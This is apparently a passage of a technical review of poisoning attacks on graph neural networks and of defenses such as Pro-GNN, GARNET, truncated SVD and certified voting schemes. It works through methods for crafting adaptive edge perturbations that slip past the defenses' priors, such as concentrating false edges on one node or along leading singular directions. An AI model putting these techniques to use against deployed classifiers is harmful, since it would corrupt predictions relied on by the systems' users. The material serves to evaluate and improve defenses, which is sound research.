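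Much of this gap remains in tests of newer learners. The original experiments on FocusedCleaner, SG-GSR and the higher-order method included no attack optimized against them. *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution* (2024) proposes a defense that changes how information spreads through the graph, and reports separate tests for non-adaptive and adaptive attacks. The non-adaptive test with Metattack includes Pro-GNN as a baseline and averages results over 100 runs, while the adaptive results come from a single run.

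Mujkanovic and colleagues also left out adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on graphs attacked during training. The method needs a clean graph, which a victim of poisoning does not have. If the graph is already poisoned, training the model to give stable predictions on similar graphs could reinforce the attack. An adaptive poisoning attack would also have to unroll the many attacks run during training, which takes a lot of computation.

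Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked on the earlier study, followed it up with *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*. They report that adversarial training can be a state-of-the-art defense against altered edges, after correcting problems in earlier experimental setups and using flexible networks that learn how to spread information across the graph. The failure of most defenses in the earlier study therefore does not mean that every defense must fail, although the difficulty with poisoned training graphs remains.

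### What a realistic attacker knows

The adaptive attacks assume perfect knowledge of the model, its parameters and the data. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) calls such access "a strong but often unrealistic assumption." Its benchmark includes seven attacks, nine defenses and more than 453,000 training runs. It excludes attacks designed to get around a particular defense, and attackers and defenders do not know each other's methods. GARNET represents the methods that use supervision to improve the graph, and Pro-GNN is mentioned only as an alternative.

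The choice of attack affects which defenses look good. Ngo and colleagues tested attacks that each try to change the prediction for one node. When the attacks changed one edge before training, they succeeded on about 29% of Cora targets against an undefended GCN, 21% against GARNET and 8% against GNNGuard. GNNGuard was the best defense on the citation graphs. In the earlier study, it also had the highest poisoning score on graphs poisoned to attack the GCN, but attacks designed against GNNGuard itself reduced that score from 0.26 to 0.10.

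The two studies therefore report largely similar effects for GNNGuard against attacks designed for a GCN, but they differ on whether those are the attacks to plan for.

Ngo and colleagues ran one attack, PR-BCD, directly against defended models and report only marginal differences from the version computed against a GCN. Knowing the defense may be of little use to an attacker, but a standard attack aimed at a defended model may also be too weak a test, since the attack on Pro-GNN worked only after several adjustments. A small difference is hard to interpret unless someone has first tried to remove the obstacles that the particular defense poses to the attack.

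Their benchmark also contains a result that undermines the usual transferred test. It comes from L¹D-RND, a very simple attack they designed that uses no model. The attack randomly decides whether to add or delete an edge at the target. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most links. To delete one, it picks from a sample of the target's neighbors based on the size of the features around each neighbor.

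Against an undefended GCN, this was the weakest of the seven attacks on average. Against GARNET, it was among the strongest. With five changes per target before training, it succeeded on these shares of targets:

| Graph | GCN | GARNET |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 34.7% | 52.0% |
| Citeseer | 42.9% | 58.3% |
| Pubmed | 23.2% | 38.7% |

GARNET did worse than no defense on all three graphs, at this budget and every smaller one. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of almost 19 points for GARNET on Cora. Links to well-connected nodes may affect the leading eigenvectors that GARNET uses to rebuild the graph. The attacker needed no knowledge of GARNET to benefit from this.

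Attackers may not know which defense is in use, but that is a poor reason to test defenses only on graphs poisoned against a GCN. An attacker can still try a simple method like this one, or optimize the attack against a different defense. Graphs poisoned against Pro-GNN did substantial damage to defenses that the attack wasn't optimized against.

Ngo and colleagues found that nodes with many links were hard to attack even without a defense, so studies that leave them out make attacks look more effective than they are. On Pubmed, including these nodes lowered attack success rates by about 15 points on average. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of changes needed to fool a model usually grows in proportion to the target's number of links, and they scaled their local budgets accordingly. An attacker who can add only a few false links may therefore fail against a well-connected target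 regardless of the defense.

Mujkanovic and colleagues reply that a model which withstands a fully informed attacker is less likely to have weaknesses that a less informed attacker could find. They also place the burden of proof on whoever proposes a defense. That seems right for a method presented as robust to attack in general. A narrower claim, such as protection against attackers who use standard tools, needs less evidence, but it should still be tested on graphs poisoned to defeat other defenses and with simple attacks that use no model.

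## Why the priors give little protection against an informed attacker

Pro-GNN's priors describe how particular attacks behaved. Jin and colleagues based them partly on the changes that Metattack makes to graphs. Metattack was optimized against a GCN that didn't penalize raising the adjacency matrix's rank or joining dissimilar nodes, so its objective didn't discourage either change. An attacker who knows Pro-GNN's penalties can look for harmful edges that keep them low.

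Let $\mathcal P$ be the set of graphs that fit the priors, and suppose a defense could reject every graph outside it. The attacker would have to stay inside $\mathcal P$, and the worst-case accuracy would be

$$\min_{A\in\Phi(A_0)\cap\mathcal P}\mathrm{acc}(f,A).$$

Metattack's graphs lie outside $\mathcal P$, but we can't infer from this how low the minimum is. The minimum is high only if harmful graphs inside $\mathcal P$ are rare, which requires separate evidence.

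The attacker has many pairs of nodes to choose from. Cora has about 3.1 million pairs, and an attacker with a 5% budget changes about 250 of them. Even if the priors ruled out 99% of them, about 31,000 would remain.

Pro-GNN is easier to attack because it penalizes unusual graphs instead of rejecting them. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attacker can cancel the influence of the defense's penalties by adding them to the attack's own objective.

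Researchers still design defenses around the traits of known attacks. Song and colleagues, for example, give special treatment to nodes that have few links or differ from their neighbors, because existing attacks tend to affect or produce such nodes. They suggest adding more traits as attacks evolve, which means the defense adapts only after the attacks have changed.

### What each term leaves open

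The feature-smoothness term relies on papers with similar words sharing a topic, but many don't. On Cora, the GCN classifies 83.5% of test papers correctly on the clean graph, while the graph-free baseline classifies 62.1% correctly. So for at least 21% of test papers, the baseline predicts the wrong topic from the words and the GCN uses citations to predict the right one. An attacker can link such a paper to papers on the topic its words wrongly suggest. The feature term penalizes these links little because the papers have similar words, but the links damage the predictions that depend on citations.

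Edges between classes are also common in clean graphs. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, about 20% of Cora's edges and 26% of Citeseer's connect nodes of different classes. On Cora that is roughly 1,000 genuine edges, four times as many as an attacker adds at a 5% rate.

The adaptive attacks on Jaccard pruning show that a feature filter may achieve little. The attacker had to choose pairs of nodes with at least some words in common, but those pairs shared a class no more often than the pairs chosen in attacks on the GCN. Against Pro-GNN, the attacker apparently did not even need similar nodes, since the successful edges joined nodes at least as dissimilar as those joined in attacks on the GCN. A heavier feature penalty might have changed that, but it would also have removed more genuine edges.

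The sparsity penalty does not guard against deletions, because deleting an edge lowers it. Deletion also cannot raise the unnormalized feature penalty, because every edge adds a nonnegative amount to it. Deletion can lower the nuclear norm too. Three fully connected nodes without self-links have a nuclear norm of 4, which drops to 2.83 when the attacker deletes one edge. Shrinking the singular values of this damaged graph leaves the missing edge at zero, so the penalty does not restore it.

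This gap matters less in global attacks, where attackers mostly add edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deletions matter much more in attacks on individual nodes. If a paper in a citation graph has only three or four links, deleting one removes a large share of the evidence about its topic.

The closeness term $\|A-S\|_F^2$ ties the learned graph to the poisoned one. Jin and colleagues justify it by noting that attackers try to make small changes, so the clean graph should be near $A$. It is, but so are a vast number of other graphs. Removing an edge completely raises this term by 2, whether the edge is false or genuine. At the largest $\alpha$ in their sensitivity tests, the sparsity penalty falls by only 0.13 in return. For the removal to lower the total loss, the nuclear norm, the feature term and the classifier's loss must offset the rest, and an informed attacker chooses edges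 whose removal reduces them little. The defender cannot drop the closeness term, because the penalties alone favor an empty graph.

### Edges that the labels do not reach

The classifier's loss covers only labeled nodes, and in a two-layer GCN, a labeled node's prediction depends on its own links and its neighbors' links. If neither endpoint of an edge is labeled or linked to a labeled node, the edge can affect the loss only slightly, by changing the link counts used for normalization. *SLAPS* (Fatemi, El Asri and Kazemi, 2021) calls such edges "starved" and reports that they make up 48.8% of edges in Cora, 65.2% in Citeseer and 91.6% in Pubmed. Training gives no direct signal about them, although they affect predictions for unlabeled nodes.

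Those counts use the classic splits, with only 140 labels on Cora. Pro-GNN's experiments used about 250 on a slightly smaller version of the graph. Fatemi and colleagues also derived the probability that an edge is starved in a random graph with $n$ nodes, $m$ edges and $q$ labels:

$$\left(1-\frac qn\right)\left(1-\frac q{n-1}\right)\prod_{i=1}^{2q}\left(1-\frac{m-1}{\binom n2-i}\right).$$

The formula gives about 36% for Pro-GNN's version of Cora. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since the formula overestimated the classic split, giving 59.4% when the actual count was 48.8%.

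A deeper network reaches more edges, but Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Graph Inference with Limited Supervision*, found that this does not solve the problem. With 120 labels on Citeseer, hundreds of nodes still had no labeled node within four steps. They attribute this to the common practice of keeping only each node's strongest links, which can cut a node off from the labels, and they add links back to labeled nodes. Fatemi and colleagues instead train the graph on a second task, reconstructing features after adding noise to them. They also mention the simpler remedy of pulling the graph toward a structure chosen in advance. Pro-GNN's priors already do this for edges that get no supervision from the labels, so in those parts of the graph $S$ depends almost entirely on the poisoned $A$ and on penalties the attacker knows.

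An attacker who hides false edges where they don't affect the training loss gives up some power, because those edges can't directly corrupt the GCN's parameters, which is how Metattack did much of its damage. The edges can only change predictions for nearby nodes.

### Three false edges instead of one

The nuclear norm seems the hardest penalty for an attacker to satisfy, because a false edge between two communities breaks the pattern of repeated rows. An attacker can get around this by adding more false edges, so that together they form a repeated pattern of their own.

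In the earlier six-node example, with groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} and a self-link on every node, one false edge raised the nuclear norm from 6 to 7.46. Now suppose the attacker links node 3 to all three members of the other group. Nodes 1 and 2 have identical rows, and so do nodes 4, 5 and 6, so every eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue has the form $(a,a,b,c,c,c)$. The eigenvalue equations are

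$$\mu a=2a+b,\qquad \mu b=2a+b+3c,\qquad \mu c=b+3c.$$

Eliminating $a$, $b$ and $c$ leaves

$$\mu^3-6\mu^2+6\mu+6=0,$$

with roots 4.26, 2.34 and −0.60. The singular values are therefore 4.26, 2.34 and 0.60. Their squares add up to 24, the number of ones in the matrix, as they should. The nuclear norm is 7.20, less than with a single false edge. With two false edges, from node 3 to nodes 4 and 5, it is 7.68, so the third edge lowers the penalty.

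| | One false edge | Three false edges |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 3 |
| Nuclear norm | 7.46 | 7.20 |
| False edges, after shrinking singular values by 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Node 3's genuine links, after shrinking | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Other genuine links, after shrinking | 0.71 to 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.80 |

The shrinkage that cut a single false edge by more than half now removes only a quarter of each false edge's weight, and it weakens node 3's genuine links more. The attack is also stronger before any defense, because the false neighbors supply 49% of the total weight in node 3's normalized sum, compared with 23% for one false edge.

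Part of this result depends on the self-links, which Pro-GNN's $S$ does not have. Without them, the nuclear norm is 8 for the clean graph, 8.29 with one false edge and 9.20 with three, so the penalty is no longer lower for the larger attack. The shrinkage still leaves the three false links with more weight (0.71) than node 3's genuine links (0.60).

The nuclear norm penalty can still fail when the groups are larger. With two groups of ten and no self-links, its best result was to lower a single false link to 0.67 while keeping the genuine links at 0.84 or more. But if one node links to all ten members of the other group, the false links keep 0.87 of their weight, slightly more than the genuine links, which keep 0.84 to 0.86.

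### Attacks on the large singular values

The same idea works on whole graphs. Adding an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ shifts the $k$-th eigenvalue by about $2v_k(i)v_k(j)$, where $v_k$ is the corresponding eigenvector. If both nodes have large entries of the same sign in a leading eigenvector, the edge strengthens a pattern that a low-rank defense is designed to keep. Pro-GNN's shrinkage barely affects such a pattern, because subtracting 0.8 removes 4% of a singular value of 20 but 80% of a singular value of 1.

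Entezari and colleagues used their star argument to work out when truncation should remove an attack. Nettack makes $d+2$ changes around a target with $d$ links, so the largest singular value of those changes is $\sqrt{d+2}$. Truncation should discard the attack if this value is below $\sigma_r$, the smallest singular value the defender keeps. For $r=10$, they estimated that fewer than 0.4% of nodes in any of their three graphs have too many links to meet this condition.

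The condition is too optimistic because it compares sizes and ignores directions. The singular values of $A_0$ plus a change are not simply the singular values of the two matrices combined, and a small change along a leading singular direction survives truncation. The reported results suggest a problem even without an attack that exploits this. On Citeseer, the defended GCN classified 80% of targets correctly on the clean graph and 64% under Nettack, a bigger loss than the condition would suggest. Nettack also changed features in this test, which may account for some of the loss.

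They then built LowBlow to exploit the weakness. It decomposes Nettack's changes, replaces some of their largest singular values and vectors with those of the clean graph, and adds the result to the clean graph. Truncation still helped against this attack, though much less than against Nettack. The GCN classified 31% of the Citeseer targets correctly with truncation and 5% without it.

A version based on Metattack did far more harm to truncation. Deng and colleagues ran it on Cora at a 20% perturbation rate, with GPRGNN as the classifier:

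| Defense | Metattack | LowBlow |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| Truncated SVD | 78.5 | 26.0 |
| Pro-GNN | 76.3 | 69.9 |
| GARNET | 81.3 | 77.7 |

The two attacks do equal damage to the undefended network, so moving the attack to the large singular values does not weaken it there. Truncation gains 4 points under the original attack but loses 49 under the moved one, probably because it discards genuine detail and keeps the false pattern. Truncation gives the clearest evidence on the low-rank prior because it uses no other prior. Pro-GNN loses much less, perhaps because it shrinks the small singular values gradually and also uses other terms.

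GARNET does best even though it also builds on the leading eigenvectors. Deng and colleagues attribute this to its nearest-neighbor graph, which is less sensitive to small shifts in the nodes' positions. The protection from a low-rank prior therefore also depends on how the defense uses it.

LowBlow breaks the usual limits on an attacker. It noticeably changes the degree distribution, mainly among the nodes with the most links. When Entezari and colleagues kept only the edge changes that preserved the distribution, the attack moved back to the small singular values, and they concluded that unnoticeable attacks are high-rank. Their test does not fully support that conclusion, because they filtered the edges of a finished attack and did not search for a low-rank attack that also preserves the distribution. The original LowBlow also produces fractional changes throughout the matrix, whereas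 a real attacker can only add or delete whole links.

Neither objection saves truncation. Detecting the change in degrees requires the clean graph or good knowledge of it, and a victim of poisoning has neither. Mujkanovic and colleagues also broke truncation with whole edges and an ordinary budget. For each node $j$ they computed

$$P_{jj}=\sum_{k=1}^{r}v_k(j)^2,$$

which measures how much of a change at node $j$ survives truncation. They gave each possible edge the average of its endpoints' values as a weight and used the weights to steer the attack. The values of $P_{jj}$ add up to $r$, so with $r=50$ the average on Cora is only 0.02. A few well-connected nodes have much higher values, and the attack concentrated on them. One version considered only edges with a weight of at least 0.2, ten times the average.

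When attacks changed 7.5% of the edges, those on the truncated SVD moved the large singular values more, and the small ones less, than those on a plain GCN. Some effective attacks on the plain GCN also changed the large singular values, even though nothing in the GCN required this. The pattern behind the low-rank prior therefore does not reliably describe attacks even on undefended models.

The attack on Pro-GNN may not have worked through the large singular values. The edges it added mostly joined nodes with about two links, unlike the edges that broke truncation. Pro-GNN's nuclear norm penalty may instead have been too weak to remove ordinary false edges in a sparse graph.

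### What the priors cost an attacker

A prior can be useful without stopping every attack if it rules out the most damaging edges, because the attacker then has to use weaker edges or more of them. The six-node attack needs three edges where a naive attacker would use one, and all three go to the same node. With 250 changes on Cora, an attacker could attack about 80 nodes this way.

There is some evidence that defenses have this effect. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that successful attacks on truncated SVD, GNNGuard and Soft-Median-GDC joined nodes of the same class more often than attacks on the GCN did. They take this as a hint that these defenses filter out some edges between classes and force the attacker to adapt. On a homophilous graph, adding edges within a class should usually harm an undefended GCN less than adding edges between classes.

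A defense can force an attacker to adapt without making the attack weaker. Truncated SVD, for example, lost far more accuracy under adaptive attacks than any other defense. It made one kind of edge harmless but another kind much more harmful.

Limits on access could make an attack even harder. Attacks along the leading directions rely on links to prominent users, which an attacker who controls a few new accounts may be unable to create. These limits depend on the network, though, and in a citation network anyone who writes a paper can cite a famous one.

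If Pro-GNN's priors make poisoning harder, Pro-GNN should be more accurate than a tuned GCN under the strongest known attack at the same budget. On Cora, the two models had the same accuracy under the strongest poisoning attacks, so any added difficulty for the attacker was too small to measure. The priors might help more on a graph with larger and denser communities, where the nuclear norm works better, but the adaptive tests did not include one.

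### When a defender could recover the clean graph

To guarantee that structure learning works, one would have to show that the clean graph, or one close enough to it, can be identified from the poisoned graph. But suppose two graphs fit the priors equally well and differ by at most $2\Delta$ edges. An attacker who can change up to $\Delta$ edges can turn either one into the same intermediate graph, and no method can tell from that graph which of the two was clean.

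An attacker who can change $\Delta$ edges can turn two different clean graphs into the same poisoned graph if they differ by at most $2\Delta$ edges. Real citation networks have many equally plausible alternatives this close to them. For example, moving a paper's two citations from one topic to another takes four edge changes and leaves an equally plausible network, while $2\Delta$ is about 500 on Cora at a 5% attack rate. Exact recovery from the graph's structure alone is therefore impossible, and any improvement has to come from the features and labels.

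The six-node attack shows that the priors can even favor the wrong answer. The true clean graph has groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and the defender can reach it by deleting three edges. But deleting just two edges, from node 3 to nodes 1 and 2, gives another tidy graph with groups {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Without self-links, the closeness, sparsity and nuclear-norm terms add up as follows:

| Candidate graph | Closeness | Sparsity | Nuclear norm |
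|---|---|---|---|
| True groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} | 6 | $12\alpha$ | $8\beta$ |
| Wrong groups, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} | 4 | $14\alpha$ | $8\beta$ |

The wrong graph has the lower total whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, and the largest value Jin and colleagues tried was 0.064. Changing $\beta$ makes no difference. Only node 3's features or the labels could show where it belongs, so the attacker should pick a node with ambiguous features and no labeled neighbors.

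Weaker guarantees are possible under stronger assumptions. The error bound of Richard and colleagues, described earlier, covers random noise but not edges chosen by an attacker. Deng and colleagues' recovery argument for GARNET holds only if the attack hardly changes the leading eigenvectors.

Standard results on matrix perturbation show when the assumption is safe. If no node gains or loses more than $k$ links, the largest singular value of the change is at most $k$. The leading directions then move very little if the gap between their singular values and the rest is much larger than $k$. This condition tends to hold when the graph has a few large communities and the attacker spreads the changes thinly. It fails if the attacker concentrates many edges on a few nodes, or if the defender keeps 50 directions and the 50th and 51st singular values are close. Even where it holds, it protects the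 matrix as a whole and not each node, because three false links are a tiny part of Cora but can be most of one paper's neighborhood.

Certificates instead guarantee the prediction without recovering the graph, which gives a lower bound on robustness that holds against any future attack. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, split the edges into separate parts, train one network on each part and classify nodes by a vote of the networks. The features of an edge's endpoints determine its part, so adding or deleting one edge can change only one vote. If 500 of 800 networks vote for the winning class for a node and 200 vote for the runner-up, it takes about 150 edge changes to alter the result.

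Splitting a sparse graph this way leaves each network with very few edges. On Cora-ML, the plain version was less accurate than a classifier that ignores the graph, which makes its guarantee useless. Gosch and colleagues therefore add artificial edges within each part, between nodes that a first network confidently places in the same class. This raised accuracy on the unattacked graph to about 76%, compared with 79% for a GCN trained without splitting.

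The method also relies on homophily, but more safely than Pro-GNN does. If linked nodes do not share classes, the networks become less accurate and the certified budgets shrink, but any guarantee the method still gives remains valid. The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot change the features. Predicting the artificial edges also takes too much computation for a graph the size of ogbn-arxiv.
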